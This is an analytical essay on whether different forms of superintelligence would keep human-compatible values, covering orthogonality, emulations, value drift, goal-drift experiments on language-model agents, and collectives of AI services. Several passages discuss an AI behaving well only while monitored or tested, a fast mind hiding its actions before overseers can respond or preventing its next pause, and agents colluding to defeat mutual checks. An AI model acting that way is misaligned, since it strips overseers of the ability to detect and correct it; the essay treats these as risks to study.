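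An agent can also have instrumental reasons to behave well. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Lincoln Cannon describes a talk in which Joshua Fox distinguished benevolence that is basic to an agent from benevolence that it finds useful. The useful kind depends on others being able to monitor, reward and punish the agent, which they might no longer be able to do if it became superintelligent. Bostrom similarly warns that a superintelligence built to calculate pi might cooperate with people while this produced the most digits, but destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce more.

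Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning extends to seeking power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, in a certain sense, but notes that the philosopher Gallow accepts some convergent goals and denies that power is one of them. Bostrom's examples of unlimited expansion involve a superintelligence with no serious rivals. A superintelligence that arrived late might find that others had already taken the available resources, and he admits that nobody fully understands how several superintelligences would affect one another's reasons.

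### How can people predict a system's goals?

Bostrom thinks we can predict a superintelligence's behavior to some extent even if the orthogonality thesis is true. If its designers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human mind, it might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Even if we know almost nothing about its final goal, we can expect it to seek things that are useful for most goals.

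The fact that a superintelligence seeks useful things is very weak evidence about whether it is benevolent. A superintelligence that wanted to cure diseases and one that wanted to make paperclips might both start by acquiring computers. Someone would have to know about their design or ancestry to tell them apart. This is a reason to be careful about inferring bad final goals from power-seeking alone. However, even a kind superintelligence that acquired enormous power could leave people unable to correct its mistakes.

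These grounds for prediction apply unevenly to the three forms. Inheritance helps only with emulations and collectives of people. Designers could try to give good goals to any system they build, whatever its form. Instrumental reasons also apply to all three forms, if the system is unified enough to pursue a goal. A loose collective such as MegaEarth, whose inhabitants want different things, might have no single goal to protect.

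### An argument that no form clearly favours benevolence

Bostrom does not compare the values of the three forms of superintelligence. One could argue from his claims that none of them clearly makes benevolence more likely, but this would require several premises that he does not supply.

1. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.
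2. A system can meet the definition of a speed, collective or quality superintelligence whatever its final goals are. Bostrom does not state this generally, but his definitions concern performance and support it.
3. It follows that a superintelligence of any form could be benevolent or harmful. Bostrom says that a highly intelligent collective need not be good or wise, and the first two premises extend the point to the other forms.
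4. The only ways to tell which outcome is likely are to examine the system's design, its inheritance from people and its instrumental reasons. The three grounds are Bostrom's. He says that there are at least three, so the word "only" is an addition.
5. Instrumental reasons do not make any form care about people for their own sake. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons for safety, but he does not apply the warning to each form.
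6. Neither design nor inheritance clearly makes one form more likely than the others to be benevolent. This is an addition.
7. Therefore, no form clearly favours benevolence. This conclusion is also an addition.

The orthogonality thesis cannot establish the conclusion by itself, since it only shows that each form could have good or bad goals. The argument depends mostly on the claim that design and inheritance do not clearly favour any form, and this claim most needs evidence. If copying a kind person reliably produced a kind emulation, people could make a benevolent speed superintelligence by choosing the right person to copy. The argument would then fail for emulations, though it might still hold for fast AIs built from scratch.

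Developers might also find it easier to recognise bad goals in a mind that reasons much as they do than in one whose concepts they can't follow. That would favour speed superintelligence over quality superintelligence even if neither system was derived from a human mind.

If the forms of superintelligence differed in their instrumental reasons, the difference would matter more for human-compatible values than for benevolence. Members of a collective who depended on one another might learn to respect agreements, and could come to value them for their own sake. They might leave people free without caring about them. But if they respected agreements only because others could punish them, they might stop doing so when the balance of power changed.

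The argument would also fail if reasoning itself tended to improve final goals. We would then have a fourth basis for predicting what a superintelligence wants, and it would probably favour quality superintelligence, which is supposed to reason best.

### Could a better reasoner discover better goals?

According to Gabriel and Ghazavi, Parfit and the philosopher Peter Singer hope that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to real moral insight. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have good reason to take this hope seriously. If Parfit's man is mistaken to ignore his pain on future Tuesdays, then final goals can be mistaken. Someone who ignores pain because it belongs to another person might be making a similar mistake. A superintelligence would notice errors in physics and mathematics that people miss, and it would be odd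 if it could not notice errors in ethics.

History gives some support to the hope that greater intelligence brings better values. Bostrom himself points out that slavery was legal and widely accepted in the American South about 150 years ago, and that Parisians enjoyed burning cats in the sixteenth century. Most people now think both were wrong, and argument seems to have contributed to the change. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

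The scientists are weaker evidence than they first seem. Many leading physicists were Jewish and had reasons to oppose the Nazis that had little to do with their ability at physics. Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. More importantly, all these scientists were human. If intelligence helps people act on sympathy they already have, we shouldn't expect it to have the same effect on a mind without sympathy.

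In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, they argue, a superintelligence would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reconsider goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. But they argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it.

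Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. For the standard argument to hold, this system must work out that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, yet never reach the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why its thinking would stop there.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the standard argument survives this objection. Dung explains one way it could. The program might be able to think that other things matter more than Go, and might even write excellent papers on ethics. But if winning is its only goal, it has no motive to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer wins. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence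 from final goals but not from the ability to think about goals.

This reply seems right about what is possible but less convincing about what is likely, because people sometimes reconsider their deepest aims and change them. Dung suggests that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But many people care about their children or their religion as deeply as they care about food, and some religious people lose their faith after thinking about it. Dung's better answer is that people and AI systems are very different, so reflection might change human goals without changing an AI's.

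Dung also discusses a more modest argument by the philosopher Peter Railton. Drawing partly on studies of psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral facts and learning to respond to other facts may depend on each other. If so, developers might find it hard to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton can accept the orthogonality thesis because he does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung replies that moral ability would still not guarantee moral motivation. The two may still usually develop together, which experiments would need to test.

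Another argument is that intelligence and good values are connected by definition. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some reason or motive to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, the version of internalism about motives implies that it would be motivated to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share who favoured both could be between 7% and 41%, and Dung expects realists to be less drawn to internalism than other philosophers are.

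Even strong internalism offers little protection. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the killing. Many internalists hold weaker versions, on which moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal or practically rational agents, or on which other motives can outweigh them.

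*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues on biological grounds that a complete separation of intelligence and values is highly unrealistic. In living things, the two evolved together, since an animal learns what it needs to know to survive and flourish. This may be right about animals, but a tiger's values, which evolved with its intelligence, are bad for deer. So even if intelligence always came with some values, we would still have to ask whose interests they served.

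### Petersen's argument from learning goals

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that many superintelligences would become ethical, using premises that Bostrom mostly accepts. He begins with the paperclip maximiser, whose seemingly simple goal leaves open what counts as a paperclip. It is unclear whether staples count, whether paperclips 20 nanometres long count even though they could never hold paper, or whether ordinary paperclips count if the maximiser has already destroyed all the paper and everyone who might use it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less dangerous.

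Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the system would have to learn what its goal is. It is hard to see how, because if it changed a final goal for a reason, whatever supplied that reason would seem to be its real final goal, and if it changed the goal for no reason, it would not have learned anything. Petersen answers that a mind can look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together without treating any as fixed. People seem to do this when they work out what they really want.

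He then argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street gives Parfit's man a counterpart called Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday arrives, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks more like two people in conflict than one person with an unusual preference.

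Software could copy itself, merge with other programs or exchange memories, so there would often be no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would therefore treat both as continuing the same project, and would likewise see itself as continuing its designers' project. To learn its own goal, it would ask what they were trying to achieve. If they had built it to make paperclips, it would discover that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' aims are also connected with other people's, and he suggests that a superintelligence that tried to fit everyone's goals into a coherent whole would be doing something very like ethics.

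This argument is better than a simple appeal to moral truth because it does not assume that the superintelligence already cares about morality. It also partly avoids Dung's point that an agent has no motive to change its final goal, since a system that is still finding out what its goal is has no settled goal to protect.

The argument is weakest where it steps back to the designers. An agent has reason to help its future selves because they can carry out its present goals. Following its designers' past wishes does not serve those goals in the same way. Someone who learns that her parents had her so that she could run the family shop may understand their wish and still become a dentist. A superintelligence with an unfinished goal might similarly treat its designers' wishes as information and fill in the goal's details some other way.

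The absence of a sharp line between self and others also doesn't prove as much as Petersen's argument requires. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but noon and midnight are still different. Similarly, a superintelligence could care about its close copies and very little about people. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

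Petersen also concedes that his argument might not apply to a simple goal. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the system might have nothing to learn about what to maximise, and people would be in serious trouble. He estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. An argument with several plausible steps can easily be unlikely to hold as a whole. For example, six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true.

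If Petersen is right, greater intelligence would improve the values of newly built minds more than those of emulations, which would start with a particular person's goals and have less left to learn. A quality superintelligence might benefit most, since it would be the best at finding a coherent set of goals. The argument from inheritance favors emulations instead, because a mind of entirely new design would have no human motives to rely on if the reasoning went wrong.

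## Would a human mind run much faster keep human values?

The best case for a benevolent speed superintelligence is an emulation of a good person. An emulation of a patient, honest doctor would begin with the doctor's goals, including her concern for her patients, so nobody would have to program those goals or train a system to acquire them. Running the emulation 10,000 times faster would not change its goals at the start, because the same model would take the same steps in less time.

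This is a much better starting point than a mind of unknown origin. But the doctor's concern for her patients developed over a few decades, among people who were roughly her equals. The emulation might have enormous power, live for thousands of subjective years and run on software that other people could rewrite.

### Choosing and testing a person

People have long experience of judging one another's characters, so they could choose to model the brain of someone whose colleagues, relatives and rivals all trusted her. A model accurate enough to reproduce her reasoning would probably reproduce much of her motivation too, since the same brain produces both. By contrast, developers of other kinds of AI can make a system very capable before they work on its goals.

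Emulation could also go partly wrong. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions copies that are humanlike without matching any particular person, and copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects. A company that wanted an accountant might stop improving its model once the accounts were correct.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how people could test an emulation far more thoroughly than they can test a person. They could save its state, make copies and put each copy through psychological tests and staged situations. They could also observe its software directly. All the copies would start with the same loyalties, so people could learn something from the tests about the copy that was later put to work.

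Speed would help with testing. At 10,000 times human speed, a test lasting one subjective day takes less than nine seconds, so a single machine could run a million of them in 100 days. If 1,000 tests produce no betrayal, we can be 95% confident that the rate of betrayal in such situations is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one betrayal in 1,000 real situations would still be 95%. A million tests without a betrayal would reduce that chance to about 0.3%.

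These calculations assume that the working emulation is still like the one people tested. Bostrom notes that test results count for less as a mind changes from its tested state. After a subjective century of work, the emulation would have memories and habits that no tested copy had. Its overseers could save and retest it, but they would have to do so repeatedly.

Tests of an emulation's values also depend on it behaving in them as it would elsewhere. An emulation that knew about staged situations would have a reason to behave well whenever it might be in one. Observing its software might expose the pretence, but only if neuroscientists could recognise a motive in a model of a brain. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.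 They hold this view less firmly than their other conclusions. However, overseers would then be least able to read an emulation's motives from its software.

There is also a moral cost. If emulations are conscious, a million tests might mean deceiving and then deleting a million people.

### Cruelty, ambition and power

A faithful copy of a cruel person would be cruel, and a copy of an ambitious one might use its speed to get ahead of everyone else. Careful selection could avoid the worst cases, but the people choosing might not care most about kindness. Shulman expects the best candidates for emulation to combine productivity, certain views about personal identity and certain values. A worker who doesn't mind being deleted, as long as another copy continues, is cheaper to use, so employers might choose that worker over a kinder person who objects to deletion.

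Power might also change someone who had always behaved well. Most people spend their lives among others who can refuse them, report them or stop being their friends. Some of what looks like good character may depend on this, and a superintelligent emulation might have nobody who could refuse it anything for long. Absolute rulers have often behaved badly, but they aren't a fair sample, because many of them fought for power or grew up expecting it. An emulation project could choose someone who had never wanted power.

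Overseers could test for corruption by giving a copy of the mind control of a convincing simulated country and watching it rule for ten subjective years, which would take under nine hours at 10,000 times human speed. Voters cannot test a candidate this way. However, the copy would have to believe its subjects were real, and if they were conscious too, a cruel ruler would really hurt them.

An AI with human motives could also be worse for some minds than one with alien motives. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik asks whether a human-inspired AI would cause more suffering than a rogue AI that did not share our values. He expects most rogue AIs to have less empathy than people, partly because parenting, which helped empathy evolve, would not apply to them. But he expects them to be less sadistic too. He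 gives made-up estimates in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering. The totals below are sums of his figures.

| Source of suffering, or of its prevention | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parts of the AI's own workforce and software that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no estimate |
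| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no estimate | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no estimate | −15 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | no estimate | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways of making the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | no estimate | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik says that the analysis has "huge error bars", so the small difference between the totals is not meaningful, and neither future is clearly better on this measure. People might want very large numbers of conscious simulations, including violent games whose victims could feel pain, whereas an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would have little use for them.

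His comparison concerns human values in general, not those of one carefully chosen person. It also counts only suffering, so an AI that killed everyone could score well even though its values would not be human-compatible. But an emulation could leave people alive and free while treating simulated minds terribly, much as kind people have often been indifferent to the animals they eat.

Tomasik also worries about AI systems whose designers get human values almost right. Such a system might create simulated people but leave out detail to save computing power, and those people might suffer from mental disorders as a result. A careless emulation project could produce the same result directly.

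### Value drift over a long life

Value drift is a gradual change in an agent's final goals that the agent did not choose and might not have endorsed beforehand. People's concerns often change between the ages of 20 and 70. A human mind run at 1,000 times normal speed would live through 50 subjective years in 18 days. Nobody has observed a human mind after even two centuries of experience.

How far such a mind's values would drift depends on what causes the change. If they move in small random steps, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so a life 1,000 times longer would produce about 32 times as much change as an ordinary one. A steady pressure in one direction could produce 1,000 times as much. Temperament may also keep drawing people back to the same concerns, so that drift might level off after a few decades. That would be encouraging, because a faithful emulation would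 have the same temperament. Ordinary human lives are too short to show which is right.

An emulation's circumstances could steadily push its values away from those of the original person. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to earn only enough to live on, because they are so easy to copy, and to return to the religious attitudes of farming societies. Those attitudes are human, so adopting them would not make a mind alien. But an emulation of a secular doctor might end up with values the doctor would have rejected, even if nobody had altered its software.

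Speed could also weaken a fast mind's attachment to ordinary people. In a passage Milan quotes from Bostrom's story of the falling teacup, the fast mind watches its friend's alarm spread slowly through his brain and nerves until his body looks like "a frozen oops". It may be hard to stay fond of someone who barely seems to move. A parent running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 18,000 subjective years for a newborn daughter to turn 18.

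An emulated parent could slow down to spend time with a human child, since emulations in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* can change speed by changing hardware. But the parent would then fall behind faster rivals, and Hanson expects speed to determine social class. So an emulation might be able to keep its human relationships but have strong reasons to neglect them.

Other people could also deliberately change an emulation's values. Shulman describes experiments that alter an emulation's software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of them to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. In a fiercely competitive market, firms might have to adopt those changes even if doing so increased the risk of insanity or altered the emulation's values. He thinks this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations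 would have considered worthless.

This was presumably one of Anna Salamon's worries in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She described emulation as "not a stable resting point", but said it might help people build safe AI. A human mind that anyone can edit keeps human values only as long as its editors want it to, and those editors may not be its owners. According to *The Age of Em*, most emulations would fear that thieves might copy them, because a stolen copy could be tortured or enslaved.

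Shulman suggests that an emulation could limit drift by agreeing in advance to be deleted after a limited period and replaced by a fresh copy of the original saved state. If each copy worked for one subjective year, none could drift further than a person might in a year. He thinks this would work best in a group of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Each fresh copy would also start without what its predecessor had learned. This hardly matters for a short task, but a project requiring centuries of accumulated understanding would need very good notes. Resetting would preserve bad values as well as good ones. If someone had saved an emulation of an otherwise decent slaveholder in 1850, every fresh copy would still approve of slavery.

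### Shulman's 50,000 years of digital history

Bostrom reports an example from Shulman of how much could happen in a fast society during one human lifetime. If the society runs 1,000 times faster than people, it goes through 50,000 years of digital history in 50 calendar years. If each of those 50,000 years carries a 0.01% risk of cataclysm, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. Over 50 years at ordinary speed, the same yearly risk would leave a 99.5% chance of avoiding one.

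A cataclysm is different from value drift, because a society could suffer a disaster without changing its values, or change its values peacefully. But the calculation applies to any small yearly chance of an irreversible change. For example, a fast society might begin with laws protecting biological people and have some chance each year of permanently abolishing them. For the laws to have a 99% chance of lasting 50,000 years, that yearly chance could be no more than about one in five million.

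The example assumes that the risk never falls, but a society might well become safer as it learned from its mistakes. If the risk started at 0.01% and halved every 100 subjective years, the society would have a 98.6% chance of escaping a cataclysm. The example also assumes that the risk depends entirely on subjective time, which seems reasonable for coups and changes in belief but not for earthquakes, which would be no more frequent per calendar year. The 0.7% figure is therefore not a forecast, but it does show that a level of stability that most people would accept in a government could be far too low for a society that lives through 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year.

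### Goal drift in language-model agents

Nobody can yet run an emulation of a human mind, so we can't observe whether its values would change over 1,000 years. The closest experiments involve language-model agents, which are language models with tools that let them act. Researchers give an agent a goal and measure goal drift, its tendency to depart from that goal over time.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. Over 30 rounds, the agents received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal without ordering them to adopt it. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget in stocks that fit the assigned goal fell below the share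 in a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2, and the maximum was 1.

Average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across models with a simple instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to minimise emissions. Drift under this pressure almost disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the assigned goal was their only goal and that they should completely ignore the other.

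Arike and colleagues also ran a harder test, which is more relevant to an emulation that gathers power for a good purpose. They told the agents to pursue profits temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer an agent had pursued profits, the more it tended to continue. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It failed only in small ways, by not selling some of its old holdings.

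To find the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier rounds with equally long meaningless text in a single message. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they kept the rounds but replaced the agent's responses with nonsense, the agents did worse as the number of nonsense responses grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

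Newer models resist pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-round test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them kept to the profit goal with almost no drift, except GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison.

The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked them to continue it for ten rounds. The standard versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a version with a 32-round temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and bought new stocks that fit it, but kept old ones that didn't.

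An agent's own history could have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 rounds and then rewrote its original instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually did too.

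These results suggest a problem for Shulman's plan to replace emulations with fresh copies. A copy that continued a long project would have to read its predecessor's notes. If the predecessor's aims had changed, reading them might lead the copy to continue in the new direction, even though it came from the original saved state. Similarly, people who take over a department often continue its policies without asking whether those policies still serve their purpose.

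However, the experiments are very weak evidence about how an emulation's values would change. They tested goals that researchers had just given the agents, whereas an emulated doctor's concern for her patients would be part of her character. Developers try to instil something closer to character through training, but neither study tested whether that changed. Arike and colleagues found that their messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. So some of what the researchers counted as drift may have been agents following these more lasting tendencies instead of their instructions.

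In a second test, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, then pressed them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models resisted this pressure. By most people's standards, an agent that drifted from its instructions would have had better values than one that followed them.

The experiments were also short. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, which a person could read in about five hours, and 50,000 years is almost 90 million times longer. And a language model's parameters do not change while it works, so clearing its history removes any drift it caused. An emulated brain, however, would change with each memory it formed.

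### Speed without a human template

The emulated doctor's speed helps only by making tests on her quicker to run. The other reasons to expect her to keep human values come from her human origin, so they don't apply to a fast AI built from scratch, which would inherit no human goals.

An emulation would start with better values than a typical AI built from scratch, but it might be less likely to keep them. Tomasik suggests that an AI built to protect its goals from all modification could think about the meaning of life without letting the answer affect what it wanted. An AI put together as haphazardly as people are might be more inclined to question its purposes.

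Running faster gives a mind more subjective time before people can respond, so it matters more whether its values can change. A perfectly stable AI would want the same thing after 50,000 subjective years, which would be excellent if its designers had chosen well and disastrous if they had made a serious mistake. A human emulation might become less cruel or less kind in that time.

### How much time would people have to correct a mistake?

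People need time to notice a problem, understand it and agree on a response. A fast mind could use each delay to hide what it had done or prevent anyone from stopping it. The table shows how long some human responses would seem to minds running at three speeds.

| Human response | At 1,000 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacting to an alarm (a quarter of a second) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3 days |
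| Reading a short warning (two minutes) | 33 hours | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| Meeting the next day (24 hours) | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| Investigating for a month (30 days) | 82 years | 820 years | 82,000 years |

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed whose values had begun to change could live through decades of subjective time while a committee investigated. This would be dangerous even if its values had changed no more than an ordinary person's sometimes do in middle age.

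Overseers could avoid the problem by pausing the emulation regularly. Suppose it works 2,000 hours in a subjective year and writes one page of notes per hour. Someone who reads 40 pages an hour would need 50 hours to read them all. If the emulation paused until its notes had been read, it could average at most about 175 times human speed, even if its hardware were faster and reviewers read in shifts around the clock. Ten people reading at the same time could raise the limit to about 1,750, but each would see only a tenth of the notes.

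So people can oversee the emulation thoroughly or get most of the benefit of a million-fold speedup, but not both. Competition would make it hard to keep pausing the emulation for review, especially if a rival's ran without pauses. Pausing also works only if the emulation can't do serious harm between pauses and hasn't found a way to prevent the next one.

Tomasik expects that people would eventually be unable to keep up with AI thinking even if AI improved gradually, and notes that this has already happened to some extent in algorithmic stock trading. He thinks people would then have to hand over control to faster emulations, AI systems they trusted, or some combination of the two. A fast overseer could respond in time, but people would need to know that its values were good and would stay good, and they would have no more time to correct the overseer than to correct the original mind.

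Eckersley and Sandberg think it would broadly be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while computers are still slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. If the first emulations ran at about human speed, people could get to know them over years and might notice a change in their character as they would in a friend's.

This would also require secure computers. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time were easy to steal. A thief with a copy of the doctor and enough stolen computing power could run her without pauses, at any speed the hardware allowed, and change her values as they wished.

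## Would a group of minds share the values of its members?

A collective of people would contain human values from the start, as an emulation of a good person would, but would not depend on one person's character. If one member turned cruel, the others might notice and refuse to help. This is the best reason to expect a collective superintelligence to have values that people could live with. But a group acts through votes, markets and chains of command, which can lead it to do things that few or none of its members want.

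### Checks, divided power and many views

Suppose a government cannot carry out an atrocity unless ten officials each do part of the work. If each official has an 80% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten comply is about 11%. Real officials influence one another, and a government can often replace those who refuse, so the real chance would be higher. Still, a ruler who needs many people's help has to persuade or frighten them, while a single superintelligent mind might be able to act without anyone's help.

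A collective can also include people whose interests an individual would overlook. The surgeons on a panel might call an operation a success because the wound healed, until a former patient on the panel pointed out that she could no longer work. A collective's founders wouldn't have to decide in advance which moral outlook is correct, since members with different outlooks can argue and compromise.

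VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence* claims that linking large groups of people into one system could solve problems that no individual could, while keeping human values "inherent at every level". Its author has spent a decade developing such systems and so has an interest in the claim. Even if every member has human values, the group may still do terrible things, as lynch mobs have. A collective might also treat its members well and outsiders badly, as many countries have.

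Robin Hanson thinks shared values matter less than a shared law. *Superintelligence 22*, the reading group's guide to the end of Bostrom's chapter 12, quotes his comparison with choosing a country to live in. Most people would look for work, low prices and safety from theft and violence, and would hardly care how the inhabitants answered a survey of their values. Hanson argues that people should similarly want robots that keep the law. He thinks that once robots were vastly more capable than people, we could live comfortably, like retirees living on their savings in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves.

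This is plausible while robots still need people as trading partners. Later, they could keep the law for themselves and change it to exclude us. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. So the robots' values would still matter, at least their willingness to keep treating people as owners.

### Many bounded services in place of one agent

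A collective of AI systems might have no human members, so the case that it would have human-compatible values has to rest on how its parts work and how people arrange them. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. They could instead develop a very wide range of AI services, each performing a certain kind of task, such as translating documents, designing machines or developing new services. Together, these services could do almost anything people wanted, though none would need broad goals of its own.

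Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system might need to know a great deal about the world, but its only task would be to translate the document it was given.

Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis against Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a very intelligent system can have a narrow goal that gives it no reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off. Bostrom's agent whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips would keep checking them because that goal includes the state of the world after it has made them. A translation system with a fixed amount of computing time and no goal about what happens afterwards would gain nothing from more computers. This argument does not establish whether developers could reliably train such a system.

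In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar collective that might arise without anyone planning it. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, with no agent being general on its own. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might assign the work, a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. People might not immediately recognise that such a network had become generally intelligent, because there would be no single system to test.

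Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single mind, because people can't easily see what a mind is thinking but can regulate transactions between agents. They could require each agent to have an identity linked to a legal owner, keep a permanent record of its actions, and pause the whole market if activity suddenly increased. However, a harmful plan might involve thousands of agents, with each owner responsible for only a small part, so investigators might not be able to say who was to blame.

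Both proposals rely on agents checking one another, which fails if the agents collude. Drexler considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. For example, people could ask several differently trained systems the same question, prevent them from communicating, and reward whichever exposed an error in another's answer. Tomašev and colleagues are less confident. They cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. Those algorithms faced the same rivals repeatedly, so a system that answered one question and then stopped would have less chance to learn to collude.

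Drexler admits his approach would reduce the problem of controlling AI but not solve it. Bad actors could misuse the services or use them to build dangerous agents. He also says researchers need to study how to prevent a collection of services from starting to act like an agent. Suppose a business uses one service to find customers, another to write advertisements, a third to set prices and a fourth to spend the profits on more computers. The business could expand indefinitely even if none of the services had expansion as a goal.

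### Institution design

Bostrom discusses institution design as one way to give a superintelligence acceptable values. A composite system's behaviour depends on its organisation as well as on what its members want. A group under a dictator may act as though it had the dictator's goals, while a democratic group may act on something like a compromise between its members' goals. A state could even follow policies that every citizen hated, if it prevented them from organising a revolt.

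Bostrom's main example is a group of emulations with decent motives. People want to make the emulations more intelligent but worry that the changes might corrupt those motives. They could first enhance a few members and have a panel of unenhanced members examine them. If the panel found no corruption, the rest would receive the same enhancement. If it did, the corrupted members would lose their role in important decisions, and the others would outnumber them. Repeating this process in small steps could make the group much more intelligent while keeping the reviewers close in intelligence to the minds they reviewed.

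This seems much better than enhancing everyone at once, but mistakes could accumulate. If each step had a 2% chance of causing corruption that the panel missed, the chance of completing 20 steps without any would be about 67%. After a missed corruption, the next panel would consist of corrupted members, who might be unable or unwilling to recognise further damage. The procedure also needs decent members to begin with, and Bostrom presents it mainly as an additional safeguard for such a group.

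*Superintelligence 22* warns that selection makes it harder to design values and institutions, because the members and arrangements that spread may not be the ones designers chose. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, notes that verifying that each agent is safe does not show that the whole system is safe, because agents delegate tasks and combine their abilities.

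### How a vote can produce what members oppose

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe sit on a council that must decide whether to build a dam. They agree that they should build it only if the region needs the power and the valley's residents would get a fair deal.

| | Does the region need the power? | Would residents get a fair deal? | Should we build the dam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
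| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on each premise and draws the conclusion, it will build a dam that two of its three members oppose. A direct vote would reject the dam, even though a majority accepts each reason for building it. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma, and it arises here although no member has reasoned badly or voted dishonestly.

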